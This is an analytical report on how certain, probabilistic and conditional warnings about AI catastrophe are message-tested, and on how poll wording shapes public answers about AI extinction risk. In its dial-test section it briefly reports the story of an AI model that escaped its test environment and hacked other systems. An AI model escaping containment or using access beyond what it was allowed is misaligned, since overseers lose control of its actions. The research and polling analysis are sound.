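# Message tests of certain and hedged warnings about AI catastrophe

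## What are certain, probabilistic and conditional AI warnings, and how are they tested?

Researchers, company executives and protest groups have warned for years that artificial intelligence could kill or permanently disempower humanity. Some say the catastrophe will happen, some give odds, and some tie it to a condition, usually the building of superintelligence, meaning AI that far outperforms humans at nearly every mental task. In message tests, campaigners, pollsters and academics show people a message and measure their response to learn which warnings the public believes and which raise support for regulation.

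The wording of AI warnings became the subject of a public dispute in September 2026. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had just resigned from the AI company Anthropic, accused the leading labs of "gambling with our lives" in a post that drew over 110 million views, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). Evan Hubinger, who leads a safety research team at Anthropic, backed Coxon and put the odds of human extinction within a decade above 10 percent. Many observers saw Hubinger's post as either a communications blunder or deliberate fear marketing.

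### The three kinds of warning

A certain message states that the catastrophe will happen, without a probability or qualifier. Louis Bergman, a protester quoted in the Islington Tribune's *Stark warning from protesters calling for AI pause*, came close to this with "It's going to turn out bad", meaning that the listener, the listener's children and everyone they had ever met would die. Bergman then added "one proviso", that people might still get sensible regulation in the short time left.

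A probabilistic message presents the catastrophe as possible but not certain. Some give a number, such as Hubinger's figure or the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of 10 to 20 percent, and others use words such as "could" and "may."

In a conditional message, catastrophe follows if something else happens first. The best-known example is the title of a book by two researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian non-profit: *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2025). They write that if any group anywhere builds an artificial superintelligence with anything like current techniques and understanding, then "everyone, everywhere on Earth, will die", and add that they are not exaggerating. The title drops the conditions about techniques and understanding, and most people who encounter the warning will encounter only the title.

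A "hedged message" is any warning that qualifies its claim with a probability, a condition or an admission of uncertainty. Even the book's title counts as hedged by this definition, because it presents the outcome as certain if someone builds superintelligence, without predicting that anyone will.

Most real warnings mix these kinds. The campaign group ControlAI tells visitors to its website that if anyone develops superintelligent AI, "this could cause the extinction" of humanity, which combines a condition with "could". PauseAI's *The extinction risk of superintelligent AI* adds a number, reporting that AI researchers on average see a 14 percent chance that superintelligence, once built, leads to very bad outcomes such as extinction. PauseAI then asks readers whether they would board a test flight with those odds of crashing. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley whom PauseAI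 (2026) quoted before a London protest, used the same form with a range of 10 to 50 percent and a comparison to Russian roulette. Paul Christiano, a former head of alignment at OpenAI who has joined its board, used two conditions. If people build superintelligence without better alignment, Christiano expects them to lose control of it permanently, and if that happens, "most people could die". Even "Stop AI, Or We're All Gonna Die!", the slogan in a press release from the protest group Stop AI (2025), is conditional, because the "or" means "if we do not stop".

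Campaigners rarely warn that disaster is certain whatever people do, because anyone who believed that would have little to campaign for. Bergman adds a proviso, and Yudkowsky and Soares write that "the situation is not hopeless", since people can still prevent the machine's creation. A researcher who tests campaigners' own expressions of certainty will therefore nearly always be testing certainty about the result together with a way to avoid it.

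One widely quoted warning fits none of the three kinds well. On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement whose signatories included Hinton, fellow Turing Award winner Yoshua Bengio, and the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) gives it as "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside other ...". The statement gives no number, date, mechanism or condition. The word "risk" implies a chance of unspecified size, and the claim is about priorities, so people with very different forecasts could sign it. Yudkowsky and Soares did, and so did Anthropic's Dario Amodei, who told Axios in 2025 that there was a 25 percent chance of things going "really, really badly". Pollsters have put the sentence to the public several times,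 and majorities in national samples have agreed with it, but agreement reveals little about how likely a respondent thinks extinction is.

### Conditional and unconditional probabilities

The relation between a conditional warning and a plain forecast is a line of arithmetic:

P(catastrophe) = P(built) × P(catastrophe if built)

Here "built" means that somebody builds superintelligence, and the formula assumes that the catastrophe cannot happen any other way. Suppose someone gives a 60 percent chance that superintelligence gets built and a 95 percent chance that it then kills everyone. Their forecast is 0.6 × 0.95 = 0.57. This person is almost certain of the claim in the book's title but thinks extinction is only slightly more likely than not. If they came to expect governments to step in, and lowered their estimate of the chance of building to 10 percent, their forecast would drop to 9.5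 percent, a little below Hubinger's figure, but they would believe the book's thesis as strongly as before. Someone else might also reach 57 percent by being 95 percent sure that superintelligence will be built and only 60 percent sure that it would kill everyone. The two agree on the forecast but disagree on whether building superintelligence means nearly certain death, which is the question that matters most for a ban.

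The same problem arises in surveys. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace and colleagues (2024) asked 2,778 AI researchers both conditional and unconditional questions. They told respondents to assume that high-level machine intelligence "will at some point exist" and asked how good or bad it would be in the long run. They also asked, without that assumption, how likely "future AI advances" were to cause extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take part. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, he objected that not every researcher takes the arrival of such a machine as given, and that almost any answer to the questions assuming it could be used to support alarming conclusions. His second objection is too strong,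 because a respondent can assume the machine exists and still put the risk at zero. But a journalist who reports a conditional answer as an unconditional forecast does inflate it.

A parenthetical note can also make a question conditional. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) put the unconditional extinction question to the audience of a book talk at Harvard and added, "Assume that companies developing AI technology proceed largely unimpeded by external intervention." They acknowledge that this may have raised estimates relative to the researchers' answers. Extending the earlier example shows how large the effect could be. Suppose a respondent thinks the chance that superintelligence is built is 60 percent overall but 90 percent if nobody interferes, and that the chance of extinction if it is built is still 95 percent. With the same beliefs,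 the respondent should answer 57 percent to the plain question, about 86 percent to the "unimpeded" one, and 95 percent to one that assumes superintelligence exists. To convert one answer into another, a researcher needs the same respondent's estimate of how likely the condition is, which surveys seldom collect.

Multiplying poll results can't recover the missing number either. *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), Bryson Gillette's survey of 2,000 US adults, found that 67 percent expected superhuman AI to be developed, and half thought it very likely that advanced AI would do significant harm "if developed without proper safeguards". Because these figures are shares of respondents, their product, about a third, is not the public's probability of harm. It isn't necessarily the share of people who hold both views either, which could be anywhere from 17 to 50 percent, depending on how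 far the two groups overlap.

### Five kinds of test

An opinion poll records what a sample of people think at one moment. Before asking about superhuman AI, Bryson Gillette gave respondents a description of the technology. It said that critics warn of extreme risks and that many researchers expect the step from expert-level to superhuman AI to be fast. The description may well have shifted some answers, but the poll cannot show whether it did because there was no comparison group without it.

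In a survey experiment, researchers randomly assign respondents to read different messages and compare their later answers. A control group reads no message or an unrelated one. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average in everything except the message, so the difference between their average answers, called the treatment effect, can be attributed to it. Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, gave Americans one of five reading packets and analysed the 815 responses that passed a comprehension check. Four packets explained AI systems neutrally. The fifth, labelled "Doomsday", consisted of excerpts from three published articles on catastrophic risks and other large-scale harms, and it changed readers' views within a single sitting. The experiment shows that this packet as a whole had an effect, but not which feature produced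 it, because the packet differed from the neutral ones in subject, tone and sources. It also contained a hedged line, that AI capabilities "may soon rival the immense power of nuclear weapons". Survey experiments can also be affected by pretreatment, which means that respondents, including those in the control group, may already have met the message in ordinary life, making the measured effect smaller.

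A pre/post survey puts the same questions to the same people before and after a message, usually with no control group. Kestin and Soares used one at the Harvard event, where estimates of the risk rose after the talk. Unlike a single poll, this design can measure change in individuals, but it cannot separate the effect of the argument from the effect of the occasion. People who answer the same questions again right after a talk may feel some pressure to answer as the speaker would like, and the speaker at Harvard was Soares, who co-wrote the study.

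MaxDiff is a ranking method in which respondents repeatedly pick the best and worst messages from small sets, and analysts turn the picks into a score for each message. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tested messages on 1,063 people and found that existential risk was the weakest theme. Because the scores are relative, even the top message may not change anyone's mind, and a message that ranks last can still worry people who had never considered the issue.

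Dial tests come from political advertising. Focus-group participants turn a dial up or down as they listen to a script, which shows the researcher which sentences win them over or put them off. *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) summarises two rounds that the research firm Engagious ran in July and August 2026 with conservative and liberal men and women. Between rounds, the firm replaced warnings from AI executives with the story of an AI model that had escaped its test environment and hacked others, and catastrophic risk began to seem plausible to participants. But the firm also rewrote other parts of the script and did not assign participants to versions at random, so the tests are weak evidence about why the second script worked, though they are useful for drafting a speech.

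Of the five, only the survey experiment's design can show that a message caused a change, and even that finding applies only to the whole message as written.

### What the tests measure

Message tests commonly measure four outcomes. Perceived risk is how likely or serious respondents think the catastrophe is. Credibility is how believable they find the message or the person delivering it. Policy support is whether they favour a measure such as mandatory safety testing or a ban on superintelligence, and intention to act is whether they say they would sign, donate, vote or protest. Campaigners also care about other outcomes. In an internet forum post asking who was testing AI safety messages, Yanni listed attention, memory, liking and associations alongside persuasion to act. Surveys mostly don't measure attention, because respondents are paid to read the messages.

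A less credible warning could raise perceived risk more than a credible one. In an invented example, a listener puts the risk of AI catastrophe at 5 percent and moves part of the way towards whatever a speaker claims. If a speaker says catastrophe is certain, the listener finds the claim hard to believe and moves only a tenth of the way, to 14.5 percent. If a more cautious speaker puts the risk at 20 percent, the listener trusts the claim more and moves half of the way, to 12.5 percent. Which message appears more effective in a study could therefore depend on whether the researchers measured credibility or perceived risk.

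Participants in Engagious' first round backed all six proposed measures whether or not they worried about future catastrophe. People may want a "kill switch" in AI systems because they worry about jobs or children, or dislike technology companies. When support is already that broad, a frightening message can add little. People can also agree with a warning about AI without worrying much. In a June 2023 poll by the research group Rethink Priorities, an estimated 59 percent of US adults agreed with the Center for AI Safety's statement, while 68 percent worried about AI in daily life only a little or not at all. The pollsters cautioned that agreement with the statement might not translate into support for specific policies.

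Concern about AI does not necessarily lead to action. Trippenbach and colleagues cite polls in which around 60 percent of people say they are concerned about losing control of AI, but note that the issue has low salience, with people ranking war, climate change and unemployment as more important. Warning people that catastrophe is certain could make the matter seem urgent, or it could persuade them that nothing they do will help, which would raise perceived risk and lower the intention to act together.

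### The dispute over plain speaking

The best-known case for bluntness is *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* (Soares, 2025), by one of the book's authors. Soares argues that listeners take their cue from the speaker. They will treat the danger as an embarrassing belief if the speaker does, and are more likely to take it seriously if the speaker treats it as an obvious and serious threat. Soares thinks watered-down warnings fail because people notice the mismatch between the warning and the proposal. The essay's example is SB 1047, a vetoed Californian bill that would more or less have required AI companies to file annual safety reports. Soares says it "smells fishy" to ask for annual reports if you really believe everyone is going to die, so politicians read such proposals as ordinary meddling with a growing industry. In the discussion under the essay, Soares adds that safety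 researchers argue over whether the chance of doom is 25 or 90 percent, and so convey only "wishy-washy uncertainty" when an official asks how bad things look, even though both camps think the race to superintelligence is reckless.

The evidence in the essay consists of anecdotes and endorsements. At one dinner, the other guests made mild remarks about Iran and nuclear material, and an elected official replied that superintelligence might wipe everyone out. Of seven national security professionals whom the authors approached about the book, five praised it strongly and one gave a qualified statement. Soares acknowledges that the responses were filtered, since few famous people answered cold emails and most elected officials declined to comment publicly. People who agree to read a book and endorse it are also far from a random sample of voters. A commenter objected that the dinner story is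 evidence about which beliefs are well received but provides little evidence about how to express them.

Trippenbach and colleagues expect the opposite. They draw on terror management theory, psychological research on how people defend themselves against reminders of their own death, and predict that a message as stark as the book's title will catch attention and then be "actively dismissed by most members of the public". Critics who know the field better have dismissed it for other reasons. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) complain that such a categorical title leads the reader to expect a book full of evidence, which they did not find. A commentator in Fortune (2026) was also bothered by a lack of detail and thought Coxon's warning was less valuable than it could have been, but rejected harsher critics' view that it did more harm than good.

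Ruthenis (2025), in *The Sorry State of AI X-Risk Advocacy, and Thoughts on Doing Better*, argues that persuasion works best the first time, because a failed attempt leaves the listener with a ready-made opinion that later arguments must dislodge. If that is right, a categorical warning that people reject also makes them harder to persuade later, and a test that measures answers once, minutes after reading, would miss that effect. But Ruthenis is criticizing small protests that make the cause look fringe, and calls for more articles like a blunt one that Yudkowsky wrote for *Time*, so the essay doesn't support hedging as such.

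Hedging also has risks. One participant in the discussion of Soares's essay said that people hear "even a small chance matters, because the stakes are huge" so often that they have learned to ignore it. Giving a probability does not always reassure people either. Axios observed that a researcher's "10 percent" can be shorthand for deep uncertainty, but a passenger who heard the same figure from Boeing's head of safety would get off the plane.

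The two camps also object to somewhat different things. Soares objects to evasion, but concedes in a footnote that apparent overconfidence can provoke a backlash. The model sentence Soares offers, that the race to superintelligence is "ridiculously risky", is blunt without being certain. Trippenbach and colleagues object to reminders of death. A hedged statement such as "I think there is a 20 percent chance that AI kills everyone" would satisfy Soares's demand for candour, but it is still a reminder of death and would trigger the reaction that Trippenbach and colleagues predict.

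## How much do poll answers about AI catastrophe depend on the wording?

How people react to a warning depends partly on what they already believe, and national polls are the main evidence of those beliefs. By autumn 2026, most Americans were telling pollsters that they worried about AI and wanted its makers to slow down or accept rules. The majorities ranged from narrow to overwhelming, and the questions also varied widely.

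### American opinion in autumn 2026

Seventy-three percent of US adults were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival", according to Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on 30 September. Thirty-eight percent of adults were very concerned. Eighty-six percent favoured requiring AI companies to meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development", and 9 percent opposed it.

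The same pollsters offered four options for the pace of development. Thirty percent chose stopping work on powerful AI systems until someone can evaluate their safety, and 47 percent chose slowing down. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), published on 18 September, also found that Americans wanted to slow development but not stop it. A week earlier, Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause* (2026) reported that more than two-thirds of voters backed a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar to pause AI and ban superintelligence. These results can all be right, because 77 percent of the Quinnipiac respondents wanted either a stop or a slowdown, and someone who prefers a slowdown may still back a pause if the alternative is no bill at all.

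Polls on whether AI is moving too fast agree more closely, at least in their headline figures. Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026), published on 8 October, reported a poll by the AP-NORC Center for Public Affairs Research in which 27 percent of adults called the pace about right and 8 percent too slow. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) put the share at 63 percent, from a survey of 17 to 23 February. But 16 percent of Pew's respondents said they were not sure, while the three AP-NORC answers add up to 99 percent, which leaves almost no one undecided. Among the people who gave Pew an opinion, 75 percent said too quickly. Concern about the pace may have eased between February and October, or people who would have told Pew they were unsure may have told AP-NORC that the pace was about right.

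At the end of September, the public affairs firm Bryson Gillette asked 1,000 registered voters specifically about superintelligent AI, which it defined for them as AI smarter than humans at nearly everything. *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) reported that 58 percent opposed companies building it. Bryson Gillette is the only sponsor the article names.

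### What each question asks people to accept

Someone can worry that AI might threaten humanity without thinking it probably will, so it helps to sort the questions by the claim respondents have to accept. None of these polls asks people to accept that AI will destroy humanity whatever happens. Bryson Gillette came closest by asking how much control humans would keep over superintelligence, but its question was about what would happen if companies built it, and humans could lose control without going extinct. The poll behind *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026), from the online magazine The Argument, used the word "likely". Two older surveys asked only what AI could do: a YouGov poll summarised by the Miami radio station WIOD in *Poll* (2023), and the advocacy group Demand Progress' *2025 Nationwide Online Generational Survey of (n2000) Adults* (2025).

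| Type of claim | Poll | Sample and date | What respondents accepted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Will happen, if a condition holds | Bryson Gillette, in Mousicos | 1,000 registered voters, end of September 2026 | Humans would keep little or no control over superintelligence | 61% |
| Likely | The Argument | 3,008 registered voters, 29 May to 3 June 2026 | Humanity will go extinct because of AI | 27% |
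| Possible | YouGov, in WIOD | Registered voters, reported August 2023 | AI could someday threaten the existence of the human race | 75% of Democrats, 78% of Republicans |
| Possible | Demand Progress | 2,000 adults, 6 to 11 September 2025 | People could soon put AI to dangerous uses, or AI could blackmail users | 63% |
| Concern | Quinnipiac University Poll | Adults, released 30 September 2026 | Concern that AI could threaten human survival | 73% |

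Far fewer people call extinction likely than call a threat possible or say that the possibility concerns them. The gap is 35 to 50 points, but the change from "likely" to "could" may not account for all of it, because the polls reached different populations over three years and asked about different harms. The Argument's question was about the end of humanity, while Demand Progress gave blackmail as one of its examples. Only the two polls from late September 2026 in the table came after Coxon's resignation and the public argument that followed.

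"Likely" and "could" also mean different things, so answers would differ even if every respondent understood the questions perfectly. A person who puts the chance of extinction at 15 percent should say no when asked whether it is likely and yes when asked whether it could happen. To measure an effect of wording, a pollster has to assign the two versions at random within one survey.

Comparing questions within a single poll removes differences in date and sample. In the YouGov poll, 62 percent of registered voters were concerned about AI's growth, while about three-quarters thought AI could someday threaten human existence. Some people evidently accept the possibility without worrying about it. But "could someday" includes the distant future, and the question about concern was about AI's growth in general.

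Answers also depend on which alternatives a poll offers. CBS News found that most Americans worry that AI models will act on their own to harm people. But when the Quinnipiac University Poll asked people which concerned them more, only 33 percent chose autonomous AI agents, while 52 percent chose humans using AI to do harm. Someone who worries about both would be in the CBS majority but might not be in Quinnipiac's 33 percent. The Quinnipiac result also raises the possibility that many of the 73 percent are picturing a person who misuses AI, whereas most extinction warnings describe AI that escapes human control.

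Changes over time are just as hard to separate from changes in wording. When YouGov asked in 2023 about AI as a threat to human existence, Democrats and Republicans gave nearly the same answer. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports that 53 percent of Democrats but only 29 percent of Republicans called AI's risks very serious in a poll taken from 18 to 21 September 2026. The parties' views may have diverged since 2023, or the parties may always have disagreed about how serious the risks were while agreeing about what was possible.

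Questions about pace make a real drift in opinion more plausible, because their wording changed less. A YouGov (2026) poll conducted from 29 May to 1 June found that 71 percent of Democrats and 66 percent of Republicans thought AI was advancing too quickly. In the AP-NORC poll that Fortune reported in October, about three-quarters of Democrats and about half of Republicans thought so. President Trump had by then spoken out against slowing AI down, which may have moved some Republicans. Comparisons over time are more reliable still when a question is repeated word for word. The Quinnipiac University Poll did this and found that 53 percent of Americans in September expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, little changed from March.

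### What people rejected in the 2023 extinction statement

Rethink Priorities (2023) ran the most informative early poll on 2 and 3 June 2023, days after the Center for AI Safety's statement set AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. It surveyed 2,407 adults online and used a statistical model to estimate how the whole adult population would have answered. Respondents rated the statement twice, once for agreement and once for support, in random order. An estimated 59 percent agreed with it and 58 percent supported it. The wording made more difference to the other answers. Fewer people opposed the statement (22 percent) than disagreed with it (26 percent), and more were neutral when asked about support (18 percent) than about agreement (12 percent). Because the same people answered both questions, this comparison is cleaner than one between separate polls, although they may have tried to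 keep their answers consistent.

The group then asked for the percentage chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The average answer was 26 percent, but a minority of high answers pulled it up. The median was about 15 percent, and the most common answer was about 1 percent. An estimated 13 percent of adults would have answered exactly zero. Any of these figures could be reported as what the public believes, so the researchers advised reporting the whole distribution. The estimate that 87 percent of adults put the chance above zero is consistent with the YouGov result from the same summer, in which about three-quarters said AI could someday threaten human existence.

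An earlier survey is harder to reconcile with these numbers. In April 2023, Rethink Priorities offered verbal options, and an estimated 66 percent of the public chose "not at all likely". In June, about half of the public gave a chance of 15 percent or more. If opinion had stayed the same, roughly one adult in six must have been willing to call a risk of at least 15 percent "not at all likely". News about the statement might explain some of the difference, but worry about AI in daily life barely changed between the two surveys. More probably, many respondents had no settled number in mind and were influenced by the answers offered. That influence also depends on whether they click a button, drag a slider or type a figure.

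In *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI*, Rethink Priorities showed the statement to 1,101 new respondents and sorted the written explanations of the 342 who disagreed. The most common theme, in 36 percent of the explanations, was that other problems mattered more. Many people objected to the statement's comparison, and one wrote, "It's not nuclear war bad". Climate change came up often even though the statement doesn't mention it, and younger people were much more likely than older ones to cite other priorities. Only 23.4 percent of the explanations said that AI would not cause extinction, and 21.6 percent said that AI was not a threat yet.

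About 31 percent of this sample disagreed with the statement, but only about 7 percent of all respondents disagreed and volunteered that AI would not cause extinction. Disagreement is therefore a poor measure of disbelief in the danger. Some of those who disagreed still wanted careful monitoring of AI.

Rethink Priorities suggested that comparing AI with other threats might provoke a backlash, but noted that people could reject the comparison and still think the risk from AI was large. Respondents may also have made up their reasons after answering. Campaigners would be wrong to treat the 26 percent as a rejection of extinction warnings, because much of the opposition was to the statement's comparison of AI with other threats.

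### Agreement bias and sponsors

A poll's published margin of error covers only random sampling error. Fox News notes in the methods statement for a poll on AI that question wording and order can also influence results. One reason wording matters is agreement bias, the tendency of some respondents to say "yes" or "agree" whatever the statement. In AI polls, this bias usually exaggerates concern because pollsters tend to phrase the statement as a warning or a proposal to regulate.

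Demand Progress asked a question of this kind, whether AI "could be used in ways that are dangerous", and gave weapons and blackmail as examples. The wording includes several reasons to say yes and none to say no. Even so, 63 percent said yes, a smaller share than in the other polls about possibility or concern, perhaps because "unsure" was an option and a fifth of respondents chose it.

Agreement bias could account for a narrow majority, but hardly for support of 86 percent. Of every 100 respondents, 59 agreed with the Center for AI Safety's statement. If 10 of them would agree with anything, the other 49 still make up 54 percent of the remaining 90. The majority among the remaining respondents would disappear only if at least 18 of every 100 agreed automatically.

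Pollsters can reduce the problem by asking people to choose between opposing views, as in the questions about pace, or by naming a drawback, as Quinnipiac did when it asked about safety standards "even if" these slow development. They can also check whether respondents approve of everything on a list. According to Fortune, about eight in ten adults told AP-NORC that it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. Only about half said the same of promoting innovation, and slightly fewer said it of competing with China. Automatic agreement doesn't explain these differences, because it would have raised all three figures equally.

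Sponsors can influence results by choosing the questions and deciding which answers to publish. Respondents may also guess what a sponsor wants to hear. *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), from the AI Policy Institute, a think tank that favours regulation, reported on a survey of 1,007 likely voters held on 10 and 11 June. It found that 86 percent wanted a guaranteed off switch for the most powerful AI systems. An off switch is easy to support, and a campaigner who asks about one probably expects a large majority. But a university with no campaign to run found the same level of support for independent safety standards, so advocacy alone is unlikely to explain these majorities.

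A sponsor with a stake in the issue can publish lower figures than a neutral one. *The public wants a say in AI development* (Gold, 2026) describes a September poll of 1,502 registered voters for a new organisation launched by Alex Bores, a politician whom the AI industry had spent heavily to defeat. Half of the voters said AI was moving too fast, a share well below the AP-NORC and Pew figures. Suspicion of the sponsor does not always raise reported concern either. In a poll by the Institute for Family Studies (2026), 71 percent of voters described AI as "a big threat" or "concerning" rather than "intriguing" or "exciting", although some respondents seem to have thought that the pollsters were biased in favour of AI. Anyone who adjusted an answer to please the pollsters would have made the result look milder.

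### Concern is not the same as salience

A poll about AI makes people think about a subject they may seldom consider otherwise. The Argument also asked the voters in its poll to name their two most important issues, and only 6 percent included AI. A quarter of all voters thought extinction was likely but left AI out, while about 2 percent thought it was likely and included AI. So about 7 percent of those who expected extinction put AI in their top two, compared with 5 or 6 percent of everyone else. Rounding makes these shares rough, but expecting extinction seems to have had surprisingly little effect on people's political priorities.

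The magazine's headline claim that these voters "don't care" goes too far, since a voter with only two choices may care a great deal about AI and still pick prices and health care. Some people who call extinction likely may also not mean it the way they would if they called rain likely. Lakshya Jain, who directs the magazine's political data, argued that the danger stays theoretical for voters until they see its effects in their own lives. Jain compared this with abortion before the Supreme Court overturned *Roe v. Wade*, when polls showed that ending the ruling was unpopular but not how badly it would hurt Republicans. If the comparison holds, the low priority voters give AI today is a weak guide to how they would react to a serious AI accident.

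An issue's rank also depends on which other issues are listed. AI came last of the 13 issues in the poll for Bores's organisation. In a survey reported by Gizmodo, AI ranked 29th of 39, ahead of guns, climate change and abortion. It had also risen more in importance over the past year than any other topic. Much of that rise may be unrelated to catastrophe. Nearly four in five respondents worried that the government had no plan to protect workers from losing their jobs to AI.

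### Unpredictability and support for regulation

Hedged messages tell people that the future of AI is uncertain. If feeling uncertain made people want regulation, campaigners would lose little by admitting the uncertainty. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, measured separately how risky and how unpredictable people think AI is. In December 2025 they surveyed 14,239 adults in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States. Respondents rated on seven-point scales whether AI was an opportunity or a risk to human society, how predictable its consequences were, and how far they agreed that "AI requires regulation". They then chose between pairs of invented proposals for regulating AI, which varied in whether they aimed to strengthen people's safety or innovation, who would write the rules, and whether the rules would be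 national or international.

On average, people were about 12 percentage points more likely to choose a proposal if it aimed at safety. This preference was stronger among those who saw AI's consequences as unpredictable, as Lundgren and Tallberg had predicted before collecting the data. But people who find AI unpredictable also tend to find it risky, and the researchers did not compare people who saw the same amount of risk. Perceived risk could therefore explain some of the apparent effect of unpredictability.

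Support for regulation in general shows a different pattern. Its correlation with perceived risk was 0.11, on a scale from −1 to 1 where 0 means no relationship. Its correlation with perceived unpredictability was −0.07, so people who found AI less predictable were, if anything, slightly less keen on regulation. Perceived risk and unpredictability had a correlation of 0.21 with each other. These three numbers are enough for a rough estimate of the link between unpredictability and support when perceived risk stays the same:

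(−0.07 − 0.21 × 0.11) / √((1 − 0.21²) × (1 − 0.11²)) ≈ −0.10

The adjustment makes the relationship a little more negative, but it remains very weak.

The answer scales could account for a relationship this small. High numbers meant "predictable" on one question, "risk" on another and "agree" on the question about regulation. A respondent who ticked high numbers throughout would appear to find AI predictable and risky and to support regulation, which would make those answers rise together. Support for regulation correlated most strongly (0.23) with support for international cooperation, which was measured on the same agree-or-disagree scale. National differences may also distort the figures, because the correlations combine all seven countries and average support ranged from 4.77 in India to 5.59 in China.

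The study therefore gives no reason to think that seeing AI as unpredictable, apart from seeing it as risky, makes people more favourable to regulation, though it may make them want regulation that puts safety first. Even a clear correlation would be weak evidence about hedged messages, because respondents were rating the technology, and people may react quite differently to a speaker who admits to being unsure.

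## Has anyone tested certain against hedged AI warnings directly?

As of December 2026, no published experiment appears to have tested certain against hedged AI warnings directly. In a direct test, randomly chosen groups would read the same warning from the same speaker, with only the stated likelihood of the catastrophe changed. One group might read that AI will drive humanity extinct, and another that there is a 10 percent chance it will. Campaign groups may have run such tests privately, but the public advice on how certain a warning should sound rests on personal experience or on experiments on other questions.

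Some people who worry about AI think that overstated certainty damages their movement's credibility, while Soares thinks that listeners take a danger seriously when the speaker treats it as obvious. Both could be true, because the likelihood a speaker claims is separate from how confidently they speak. In the discussion of *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, one commenter rejected the claim that everyone dies if anyone builds superintelligence, but agreed strongly that people should share their concerns as if they were "obvious and sensible". A full test would have to vary the stated likelihood and the speaker's confidence separately.

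Researchers could use real forecasts in such a test. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) contrasts the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI at 99 percent, with the Turing Award winner Yann LeCun, who considers it effectively zero. But an experiment that quoted both men would vary the speaker as well as the number, so either could explain a difference in how people responded.

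### What the nearest experiments varied

The largest randomised test of extinction warnings compared headlines on different topics. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reported three survey experiments, run between February and June 2024, with 10,800 people in the United States and the United Kingdom. Participants outside the control group read five headlines, with their opening lines, about either AI's existential risks, its immediate harms or its benefits. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times to keep the writing consistent across topics. A test of certainty would also need consistent writing, but this study did not vary certainty, since everyone in the existential-risk group saw the same headlines.

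Hoes and Gilardi also ran into a measurement problem that any test of certainty would face. In their first study, they asked how likely people thought it was that AI "will cause or be capable of causing" each problem. They came to suspect that the answers mixed likelihood with severity. In later studies, they asked separately about the chance of each outcome within ten years and its impact if it occurred. A message that presents catastrophe as certain should mainly affect the answer about likelihood. With the original question, a researcher could mistake the effect of a frightening description for the effect of a claim about likelihood.

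UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* describes an experiment that varied only the date in a warning about AI and employment. In March 2024 the researchers told three randomly chosen groups that job-threatening AI would arrive in 2026, 2030 or 2060, and gave a control group no date. People given the 2026 date were not significantly more alarmed than those given a distant one. Professor Anil Menon concluded that Americans' beliefs about automation are "stubborn". If a difference of 34 years has so little effect on readers, the difference between "will" and "could" might also have little effect. But a date and a probability are different kinds of information, and people may have firmer views about their own jobs than about extinction.

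Seven Chinese experiments come closer, because they changed the numbers in a forecast. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Framing Effects of AI Unemployment Information*, compared two ways of adding detail to the statement "AI will replace 77% of human jobs in the future". One version named the sectors affected (service, manufacturing and agriculture), and the other also gave each sector's share (24, 26 and 27 percent). In all seven experiments, people who saw percentages for each part felt less threatened by AI than people who saw only the list.

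Wu and colleagues favour the explanation that people process the two versions differently. Each sector on a bare list seems like one more piece of evidence, so the threat adds up. When each sector has a percentage, readers tend to average the percentages, and the average of 24, 26 and 27 is about 26, far below their sum of 77. Participants did judge mass unemployment less likely after seeing the percentages. The percentages reduced the sense of threat even when the researchers paired them with a larger overall forecast, though mainly among people who are comfortable with ambiguous information. People who saw the percentages also supported AI research and development more.

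Wu and colleagues call the version with percentages a "probability frame", but the percentages in the example are shares of jobs, and both versions say that AI *will* replace them. Both are certain messages by the definitions used here. The experiments suggest that figures can weaken a warning's effect without making its claim less certain. If people reacted less to "a 10 percent chance of extinction" than to "AI will kill everyone", the cause could be the lower likelihood or the presence of a number. Comparing "will" with "could", with no figures in either message, would avoid this problem.

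Vividness could confuse the result in a similar way. *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid* describes an experiment in which 1,794 people in the United States, the United Kingdom and Australia each read one of several stories about harm from AI. Every story raised concern, but stories about identifiable victims raised it significantly more than stories about statistical ones. A writer who is sure of a disaster will probably describe it more concretely than one who thinks it possible, so real-world messages that differ in certainty are likely to differ in vividness too.

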